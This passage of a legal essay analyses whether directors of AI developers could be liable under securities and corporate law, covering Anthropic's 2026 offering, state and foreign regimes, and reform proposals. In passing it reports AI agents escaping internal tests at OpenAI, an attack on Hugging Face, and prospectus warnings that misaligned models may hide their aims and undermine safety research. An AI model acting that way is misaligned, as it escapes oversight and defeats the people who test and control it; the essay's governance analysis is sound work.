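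The business judgment rule does not protect directors from section 11 claims, because it covers decisions they make for the company, while section 11 concerns the accuracy of the registration statement. Directors can have good reasons for releasing a risky model and still be liable if the statement misdescribes its test results. Exculpation does not apply either, and the Securities and Exchange Commission considers company indemnification of directors for this liability contrary to public policy. Directors' remaining protections are insurance and the due diligence defence.

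#### The due diligence defence

Directors are not liable if they investigated reasonably and had reasonable grounds to believe the statement was true. For parts that a named expert certified, such as audited accounts, they need only show that they had no reasonable grounds to believe those parts were untrue.

New directors are not exempt from liability. In *Escott v. BarChris* (1968), about a builder of bowling alleys, a director named Auslander had joined the board about a month before the offering. Officers assured him that the company was sound, and he believed them. The judge held that he could rely on the auditors for the certified accounts but was liable for errors elsewhere in the prospectus, because he had checked nothing himself.

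The WorldCom case shows that relying on auditors can also be risky. WorldCom, a phone company, sold about $17 billion of bonds in 2000 and 2001, and its directors later argued that they had trusted its auditor, Arthur Andersen. In a 2004 ruling on the underwriters, Judge Denise Cote held that nobody could rely blindly on audited accounts despite red flags. A jury could treat WorldCom's reported costs as a red flag because they were strikingly low compared with its rivals'. In March 2005 she refused to dismiss the claim against Bert Roberts, the former chairman, and left a jury to decide whether he had acted reasonably. Roberts then settled for $4.5 million, the last of the twelve outside directors to do so. No court ever found that they had failed to investigate.

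### Could buyers of Anthropic's shares sue its directors?

Anthropic's directors could be liable under section 11 if the registration statement for its November 2026 offering misdescribed its safety work, the dangers of its models or how much AI was speeding up its research. No suit over the offering seems to have been reported by early December, and the public evidence to support one is weak.

#### What the prospectus warned about

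Anthropic gave investors far more warning than most companies do. The risk factors in its October filing run to 93 pages, compared with 38 in SpaceX's (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). They total 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 for Meta's offering (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*).

Some of the warnings are extreme. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes one that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic also warned that:

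- its models might become capable faster than it could develop safeguards for them;
- models that write its code and perform its safety research could undermine that work if they are misaligned, meaning that they pursue aims their developer did not intend;
- models have become better at concealing their objectives, so its ability to measure alignment may decline; and
- the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe.

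These passages make it hard for a buyer to claim that Anthropic hid the danger. Even if the prospectus still plays it down, as Mowshowitz says, investors could find blunter warnings elsewhere. Dario Amodei, for example, has publicly put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%.

A warning that something could happen does not protect a company if it has already happened. In 2021 a federal appeals court let investors sue Alphabet for describing privacy failures as a possibility after it had discovered one in its Google+ social network. If Anthropic knew in November that a misaligned model had already damaged its safety research, warning that this "could" happen would have been misleading. No public evidence suggests that Anthropic knew of such a case.

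#### AI-accelerated research

A plaintiff would probably do better to focus on how fast Anthropic was working. Fortune (2026) reported that by June 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, and engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as they had before 2025.

On November 5 METR, an outside evaluator, published an assessment based on Anthropic's internal data. It estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with research. METR (November 2026) also reviewed Anthropic's August risk report and concluded that it had understated the acceleration. On November 10 Anthropic amended its registration statement to tell investors that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated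 progress. It said it based this conclusion on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

A plaintiff could argue that this explanation was misleading, because METR had just found a large speed-up in the company's own data. The argument has several weaknesses:

- **The August report was a separate document.** Understating the acceleration there violates section 11 only if Anthropic repeated the understatement in the registration statement.
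- **METR's view was public.** It appeared two weeks before the shares went on sale, so leaving it out might not have misled a reasonable investor. A buyer who knew the truth cannot recover at all.
- **Anthropic was giving an opinion.** Under *Omnicare* (2015), a Supreme Court decision, an honest opinion is not a false statement merely because it turns out to be wrong. It can still mislead if it leaves out important facts about its basis.
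- **Faster progress may be good news for shareholders.** Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as making AI that improves itself the core of the business plan. If so, a fuller account of the acceleration might have alarmed the public but raised the share price.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. If a suit survived a motion to dismiss, a judge could order the company to show the investors' lawyers that evidence in confidence, and it might help either side.

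#### What the directors should have checked

Nobody certifies a company's statements about AI safety in the legal sense that an auditor certifies its accounts. METR would count as an expert under section 11 only if Anthropic had named it as one in the registration statement with METR's consent. Otherwise the directors had to investigate the safety statements themselves and could not simply trust the staff who wrote them.

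METR's criticism was a warning sign, much like WorldCom's suspiciously low costs. A director who read it before the offering should have asked why METR disagreed with the August report, seen the redacted evidence and checked whether the amended wording was accurate. It is not public whether Anthropic's directors did so. The underwriters also had reason to ask, since they are liable too. Anthropic (2026) named Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley as the banks supplying its prospectus.

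The trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust are not directors, so section 11 does not apply to them directly. Section 15 of the same act extends liability to anyone who controls a liable person, and a plaintiff could argue that the Trust has such control because it elects directors. The trustees could answer that they do not run the company and had no reason to know of any false statement.

#### What could buyers recover?

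Damages depend on how far the price falls. According to the Associated Press, Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each. If a serious falsehood came to light and buyers sued when the shares were worth $60, the calculation would be:

- $83 − $60 = $23 a share.
- $23 × 980 million shares = about $22.5 billion.

The defendants could reduce the damages by proving that part of the fall had other causes, such as a general drop in technology shares. An outside director who did not know of the falsehood would usually owe only a share proportional to their blame, though even 1% of $22.5 billion would be $225 million.

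Investors have little to claim for now. Fortune (December 2026) reported that on December 4 the shares stood about 45% above the offer price, and someone who still holds them has lost nothing. The price dipped below $83 in the first week, so a buyer who sold then could claim a small loss if a false statement, and not ordinary trading, caused it. Buyers must sue within one year of when they discovered the falsehood, or should have, and within three years of the offering. They must also trace their shares to the registration statement, which becomes harder once employees and early investors sell shares that the statement did not cover.

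OpenAI's directors will have the same liability if the company goes ahead with its own offering. They should be especially careful about how the registration statement describes the Hugging Face attack.

### Exaggerating what AI can do, or how safe it is

Investors who did not buy in an offering can sue under section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act and the Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 10b-5, which prohibit fraud in buying or selling shares. The rule covers press releases, earnings calls and interviews as well as formal filings, and it applies to private companies' shares too. But investors must allege facts that strongly suggest the speaker knew a statement was false or was extremely reckless about whether it was true. They must also show that they lost money when the truth came out.

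Lawyers call exaggeration about AI "AI washing". In April 2025 federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, the founder of a shopping app called Nate, with fraud, alleging that he told investors AI completed customers' purchases when workers in the Philippines were doing it by hand. Cases against large developers are usually less clear. According to Bot Mutiny, Alphabet investors have sued Pichai and the chief financial officer, Anat Ashkenazi, for allegedly misleading them about when the Gemini 3.5 Pro model would launch. Missing a launch date is not fraud if the executives believed they would meet it. Investors would have a much better case if they found an internal schedule showing that the executives already knew they would miss the date.

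Claims about safety can also mislead investors. A promise to "take safety seriously" is too vague to sue over, but "We monitor all our internal tests" is a statement of fact. A chief executive who says it while knowing that some tests run unmonitored is taking a serious legal risk. Investors would still have to show that the share price fell because the truth came out, which they probably could if an accident exposed it.

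Outside directors are less exposed than executives. In *Janus Capital* (2011), the Supreme Court held that only the person with ultimate authority over a statement "makes" it, so a director is not usually liable for what the chief executive says in an interview. But directors do sign annual reports. Coleman and colleagues advise boards to have someone compare each public claim about AI with the latest internal technical assessment before publication. If a chief technology officer has told the board that a system is unreliable, and the annual report calls it proven, the board's minutes could show that the directors who signed the report knew about the problem.

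## Would stricter liability make AI companies safer?

Stricter liability would probably make AI companies safer if it held named people responsible for specific facts, such as whether anyone was monitoring a dangerous test. Raising the damages that careless directors owe would probably do less, because companies and their insurers would pay most of the bill. The evidence for both judgments is indirect because it comes from banks, casinos and other companies outside AI. The studies also disagree.

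### Four proposals

#### A duty of "AI due care"

*Fiduciary Duties and Business Judgment Rule 2.0* (Montagnani and Passador, 2026) argues that courts should expect more of directors whose companies depend on AI. Directors would not need to read code, but they would have to know enough to ask useful questions and judge the answers. They would also have to look for risks before anyone is hurt and check that the company's systems are fair and open to challenge.

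The professors describe three ways a board can fail: neglecting to keep the records that regulators require, accepting a system's results or a supplier's assurances without question, or knowingly tolerating a dangerous system. Their paper presents AI due care as a way to interpret the existing duty of care. In an article quoted by the magazine Board Agenda, they go further and propose that the business judgment rule protect "only" directors who can demonstrate "informed stewardship".

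The proposal concerns companies that use AI to hire staff or grant credit, but it could easily apply to a developer. Under it, OpenAI's directors would have had to show, after the attack on Hugging Face, that they had asked how staff would notice an agent escaping from a test. A judge could treat failure to ask as a breach, even without bad faith. However, an exculpation clause would still free the directors from damages for carelessness, so the proposal would change little in Delaware unless lawmakers also restricted those clauses.

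The scholars Geneviève Helleringer and Florian Möslein argue that directors who decide without the AI tools available to them may eventually count as uninformed. Stanford Law School's article on self-improving AI treats this as a prediction about the duty of care, not current law.

#### Oversight claims for lawful dangers

Directors currently have little to fear from an oversight claim unless their company broke a law. In *What Should Caremark Encompass?*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Claire Hill of the University of Minnesota summarises an article in which she and Zohreh Zakiani propose to change this. They point out that the most successful claims, such as those against directors of Blue Bell and Boeing, involved obvious harm to outsiders that also badly damaged the company. By their reasoning, directors should have to monitor for such harm even when it is legal.

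The main objection to stricter liability is that it would make directors afraid to take worthwhile risks. Hill answers that oversight claims concern only the board's process, so directors who study a danger and decide to accept it would be safe from them. She expects much of the effect of stricter liability to come from judges' descriptions of good conduct, even in cases that directors win.

SolarWinds' shareholders would have had a better case under this proposed rule, though they would still have needed evidence of bad faith. The rule would matter most if a board refused to discuss a written warning that a lawful model could cause mass deaths.

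Jennifer Arlen, a law professor at New York University, has a narrower proposal, described in The Regulatory Review's *Corporate Director Liability in the Era of Cybersecurity Risks*. She would hold directors liable for failing to monitor the company for misleading statements about security, and perhaps about product safety. Deceiving customers or investors is already illegal, so a court would not have to extend oversight claims to business risk. In OpenAI's case, a shareholder could ask what the directors did to check the company's assurances that it monitored its tests closely. One drawback is that a company could reduce its directors' risk by telling the public less.

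Tabrez Ebrahim (2025) is more sceptical. In *Against Corporate Oversight*, he doubts that courts should apply the same idea of risk to every oversight claim.

#### Personal certification

After the frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which requires a listed company's chief executive and chief financial officer to personally certify its financial reports. An executive who knowingly certifies a false report can go to prison. The preprint *Sarbanes-Oxley for AI* (2026) proposes similar certifications for AI developers, along with independent audits, internal controls and a new oversight body.

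An early version of SB 1047, a 2024 California AI safety bill, would have required developers of the most powerful models to submit an annual certificate of compliance. The chief technology officer or someone more senior would have had to sign it under penalty of perjury, according to the California Legislature's summary. Legislators later removed the threat of perjury, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. SB 53, the weaker law that California passed in 2025, requires no personal certificate.

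A certificate could have made a difference at OpenAI if an executive had been required to sign one before each dangerous internal test, confirming that monitoring software was running. The hacking tests ran without that software, so the executive would have had to turn it on, delay the tests or sign a false statement. An annual certificate would have been much less useful, because an executive could have signed it honestly in January, months before the tests began.

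Certificates are useful mainly because people who have to sign a document tend to check it first, and ask their staff to vouch for the parts they cannot check. Prosecutions can still be difficult. Richard Scrushy of the hospital company HealthSouth, the first chief executive charged under Sarbanes-Oxley, was acquitted in 2005, although five of the company's former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty to the fraud.

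#### A regime for senior managers

Since 2016 Britain's Senior Managers Regime has held senior bankers personally responsible for particular parts of their bank. According to the software vendor Curvestone, the regime has four parts. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) approves people for senior roles, and each has a written statement of responsibilities. Each must take "reasonable steps" to prevent rule breaches in their area, and must follow general rules of conduct. Parliament first planned to make managers prove that they had taken reasonable steps, but dropped the idea before the regime began, so regulators must prove that a manager did not.

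Regulators have already applied the regime to a technology failure. In 2018 the bank TSB moved about five million customers to a new computer system, and many could not use their accounts. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million. In 2023 they also fined its chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for not doing enough to check a supplier's assurance that it was ready. They did not have to prove bad faith.

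If a similar regime had covered OpenAI, one executive's written responsibilities would have included internal tests. On-call staff let the test continue on June 27, so a regulator could have asked whether that executive had taken reasonable steps to ensure that security alerts reached someone senior. An outside director would usually face less risk than an executive, unless the regime also held the chair of a safety committee responsible, as Britain's does for the chair of a bank's risk committee.

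British regulators have been reluctant to make one senior manager responsible for AI. When they asked banks and others about the idea, most of the feedback was against it, according to Corporate Compliance Insights. Curvestone reports that the Mills Review, a study of AI in financial services, also recommended no new rules. But the consultation and the review were both about banks that use AI. These banks already have named managers for lending, technology and risk, while AI developers have no such system to adapt.

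### Nevada and Texas: less liability

Nevada protects directors more than Delaware does. Nevada's *NRS 78.138* presumes that directors act in good faith, on an informed basis and for the company. To recover damages, a shareholder must first rebut that presumption, then prove that the director breached a fiduciary duty and that the breach involved intentional misconduct, fraud or a knowing violation of the law. The Nevada Legislature confirmed in 2017, in *SB203*, that the shareholder must do both.

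Two cases show how much Nevada law protects directors and officers. In *Chur* (2020), the Nevada Supreme Court held that even gross negligence is not enough to make them personally liable, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig explains. In 2025 a federal judge accepted that a jury might find the chief executive of Airborne Wireless Network unreasonable or careless, but held that this would not make him liable, according to the National Law Review's *Unreasonableness Or Carelessness Is Insufficient to Prove Liability in Nevada* (2025).

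Delaware's exculpation clauses usually lead to the same result as Nevada law for careless directors. Nevada differs more in protecting everyone automatically, including officers, and in applying the same test to disloyalty. A controlling shareholder who sells an asset to a Delaware company at an unfair price can be liable without having meant to cheat anyone, whereas in Nevada the person suing has to prove intent.

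Nevada's law could also help a cautious board. It lets directors give weight to the interests of the community or society, and does not require them to treat any one group's interests as dominant. A Nevada company's directors could therefore delay a model's release to protect hospitals without explaining how shareholders would benefit, but nobody could sue them if they ignored the hospitals instead.

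Texas adopted a similar test in 2025 with *S.B. No. 29*, which writes the business judgment rule into statute for listed companies and for others that choose it. A shareholder must rebut a presumption of good faith, then prove a breach involving fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of the law or an act beyond the company's legal powers. The complaint must describe that misconduct in detail.

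The Texas statute also makes it harder to begin a suit:

- Shareholders who demand records generally cannot get emails or text messages.
- A listed company can refuse a demand if it reasonably decides that the demand is connected with a derivative suit the shareholder is expected to bring.
- A listed company can require shareholders to own up to 3% of its shares before they bring a derivative suit, according to Dykema's *Corporate Law Overhaul* (2025).

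At a company worth $1 trillion, a 3% stake is worth $30 billion. Shareholders can combine their holdings, but even large pension funds would struggle to find enough others to reach that amount. Tesla adopted a 3% threshold within days of the law passing.

Of the frontier developers compared here, only SpaceX is governed by Texas or Nevada corporate law. SpaceX and Tesla are incorporated in Texas, and xAI was first incorporated in Nevada. The developers incorporated in Delaware could reincorporate in either state if their shareholders approved.

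### Britain and Australia: more liability

Section 174 of Britain's Companies Act 2006 requires directors to show the care, skill and diligence of a reasonably diligent person. A court considers both what anyone in the role should know and what the particular director knows. A banker on an AI company's board would have to meet the general standard, and a safety researcher such as Paul Christiano would also have to use his expertise. Ordinary negligence breaches this duty, and the company's constitution cannot exempt directors from liability for it.

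Yet hardly anyone sues directors for breaching their duties. For *Private Enforcement of Corporate Law* (2009), Armour, Black, Cheffins and Nolan searched for British court filings from 2004 to 2006 and found almost no such suits against directors of listed companies. A shareholder needs a judge's permission to continue a derivative suit and may have to pay the other side's costs if it fails. *Directors' duties in the age of agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) likewise says that directors' duty to act in the company's best interests is rarely enforced.

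In 2023, ClientEarth, an environmental charity that owned 27 shares in the oil company Shell, tried to sue Shell's directors over their plans for climate change. Britain's High Court refused permission, partly because directors have to balance many considerations and judges are poorly placed to do it for them. British judges would probably also refuse permission to a charity that bought a few shares in an AI company and tried to sue its directors over AI risk.

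Australia relies on a public regulator, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC). It can ask a court to fine directors or ban them from managing companies if they did not take reasonable care. ASIC does not need to own shares to bring a case, and the fines do not go to the company.

In *ASIC v Healey* (2011), the directors of Centro, a shopping centre owner, had approved accounts that classified about A$1.5 billion of short-term debt as long-term. The company's staff and its auditor, PwC, had missed the mistake. Justice John Middleton held that directors could not leave it to others to read and understand the accounts, especially since they already knew about the debts. The outside directors received no penalty beyond a formal finding that they had broken the law. The chief executive paid A$30,000, and the court banned the chief financial officer from managing companies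 for two years.

The same reasoning could apply to a safety report. If directors know that agents have escaped from several tests but approve a report claiming that the company has never lost control of a model, they cannot blame the staff who wrote it.

The Star Entertainment case shows the limits of the Australian approach. ASIC sued eleven former directors and executives of the casino company, which had kept doing business with Suncity, a firm that brought in wealthy gamblers and had alleged links to organised crime. ASIC accused the executives of, among other things, not telling the board what they knew. Two executives settled and accepted fines and temporary bans. In March 2026 Justice Michael Lee found that the former chief executive, Matt Bekier, and the general counsel, Paula Martin, had breached their duties, but he rejected ASIC's case against the seven outside directors. If OpenAI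 were an Australian company and its directors never heard about the agents' escape, they would probably have a similar defence, while a senior executive who did hear about it would be at greater risk.

The following table applies each law to directors who approve a major decision as carelessly as Trans Union's did:

| Law | Would they owe damages or a penalty? | Who would usually take action? |
|---|---|---|
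| Delaware | Probably not, because of an exculpation clause | A shareholder |
| Nevada | No | A shareholder |
| Texas, for a listed company | No | A shareholder, perhaps with 3% of the shares |
| Britain | Damages are possible | The company under new control, or its liquidator |
| Australia | Damages, a fine or a ban are possible | ASIC |

### What happened when liability changed

Nevada gave directors more protection from liability in 2001. In *Litigation Risk and Agency Costs* (2014), Donelson and Yust compared Nevada companies with others before and after the change and found that the Nevada companies' value and operating performance fell. In *What Happens in Nevada?* (2014), Barzuza and Smith found that Nevada companies were 30–40% more likely than others to publish financial results that they later had to correct.

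These findings do not prove that weak liability caused the problems. Companies choose where to incorporate, so Nevada may attract managers who were already careless or dishonest. Barzuza and Smith think this explains much of the difference, though they found some evidence that the law also made reporting worse. In *Can Lax Corporate Law Increase Shareholder Value?* (2018), however, Ofer Eldar found no harm to shareholders overall, and possible benefits for small companies that would find lawsuits expensive.

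Other research suggests that the threat of lawsuits can discourage companies from taking useful risks. American states began to require shareholders to ask the board to act before filing any derivative suit, and 23 had done so between 1989 and 2005. In *Shareholder Litigation and Corporate Innovation* (2021), Lin, Liu and Manso compared companies in those states with companies elsewhere as each law took effect, and found that the affected companies spent more on research and their patents were cited more often. But Donelson and colleagues (2022) found no evidence that these laws had reduced derivative suits. If they are right, something else probably caused the increase in innovation.

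Even if the finding is correct, it can support either side of the argument over stricter liability for AI companies. More research and faster releases are a benefit when the products are safe, but when they are dangerous, some of the apparent loss of innovation may be the caution that stricter liability is meant to produce.

Stricter rules seem to affect who joins boards. Linck, Netter and Yang (2009) found that after Sarbanes-Oxley, audit committees met more than twice as often and directors' insurance premiums doubled. Companies also appointed more lawyers, consultants and retired executives as directors. The act changed many rules at once, so liability was only part of the cause. Naaraayanan and Nielsen (2021) found that an increase in directors' personal liability in India made people less willing to serve as independent directors, particularly at companies with higher legal and regulatory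 risk, which would include frontier developers.

None of these studies measured accidents. The closest evidence on physical harm is about companies rather than directors. In 1998 the US Supreme Court made it harder to hold parent companies liable for cleaning up their subsidiaries' pollution. *The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2021) compared subsidiaries whose parents gained protection with those whose parents did not, and found that toxic emissions rose by 5–9% in the first group. Those subsidiaries seem to have spent less on pollution control, since their production did not increase. This is good evidence that liability can affect safety spending, but directors of an AI company might respond differently from factory owners.

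### Would directors become more careful, or just keep better records?

Liability could help most by making boards better informed. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the published safety policies of twelve AI companies and gave nine of them 10% or less for oversight by a board risk committee. OpenAI and the South Korean company Naver scored 90%, and Anthropic scored 25%. Anthropic now has such a committee, but at many companies directors still seem to depend on what the chief executive tells them. Directors who might be held liable for an accident would have a reason to ask for more information.

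They might also ask for more paperwork. Montagnani and Passador warn of what the sociologist Michael Power called "rituals of verification", in which companies produce documents for inspectors while nobody examines the underlying danger. Boeing's second case shows that this worry is reasonable, because the safety committee's many meetings helped the directors win in court but did not keep the door plug from blowing off. Nobody knows, though, how many accidents those meetings prevented.

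Insurance reduces the incentive further. Baker and Griffith interviewed people in the D&O insurance industry for *Ensuring Corporate Misconduct* (2010) and found that insurers did little to monitor companies or improve how they were run. Meta's insurers paid its directors' $190 million settlement, whereas British rules forbade TSB to pay or insure Carlos Abarca's £81,620 fine. Directors have more reason to fear the smaller penalty, because they would have to pay it themselves. New AI exclusions may reduce the protection insurance gives directors, but they could also deter good directors, because the uninsured losses might be enormous. A modest, uninsurable fine or a temporary ban would give directors a personal reason to be careful without exposing them to such losses.

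The hardest objection to answer is that directors cannot judge technical risk. Experts disagree about how dangerous the most capable models are, so it would be unfair to punish a director without technical training for choosing the wrong expert. It could also be counterproductive, since directors could most easily avoid that risk by leaving the board. But a director can check whether the company ran a test, whether it tested the final version of the model, and whether the head of safety objected. Rules that make someone responsible for facts like these would be much easier for directors to meet than a rule that makes them guarantee a model is safe.

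Stricter fiduciary duties would still not make directors take outsiders' losses into account. A regulator that can act whether or not shareholders lost money comes closer to protecting them, which is a reason to prefer a version of Britain's regulatory regime for bankers to larger damages in shareholder suits.

### The alternatives

Lawmakers can also put pressure on the company and leave its directors' liability unchanged:

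- **Company liability.** The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) would make developers pay for catastrophes without proof of fault, but a single company may be unable to pay, so a proposal on the Oxford Law Blogs (2025) would make other frontier developers share the rest.
- **Licensing.** The campaign group ControlAI wants developers to need a licence, which could stop a dangerous model before it hurts anyone but would require a regulator with enough expertise to recognise one.
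- **Outside evaluators.** The FRONTIER Act, a bill described in Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), would make the largest developers hire licensed evaluators with access to unredacted records, though the Institute for Law & AI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects to letting companies choose their own.

Even supporters of company liability disagree about its form. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) identifies a central dispute over whether developers should pay for all the harm their agents cause or only for harm that reasonable precautions would have prevented.

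Petrin (2026), in *AI Accountability from the Outside In*, thinks that in the long term courts may focus on whether the company as a whole met a proper standard, and that managers' personal fault will matter little. He expects this shift because, as AI systems act with less human involvement, it will be harder to identify one person whose mistake caused an injury.

Company liability may work well for most injuries, but it works poorly when a company is close to failing. A developer that will go bankrupt unless its next model succeeds has little to lose from a larger fine. Its executives could still lose their own money and their right to work in the industry, so personal penalties might influence them when a penalty on the company would not.
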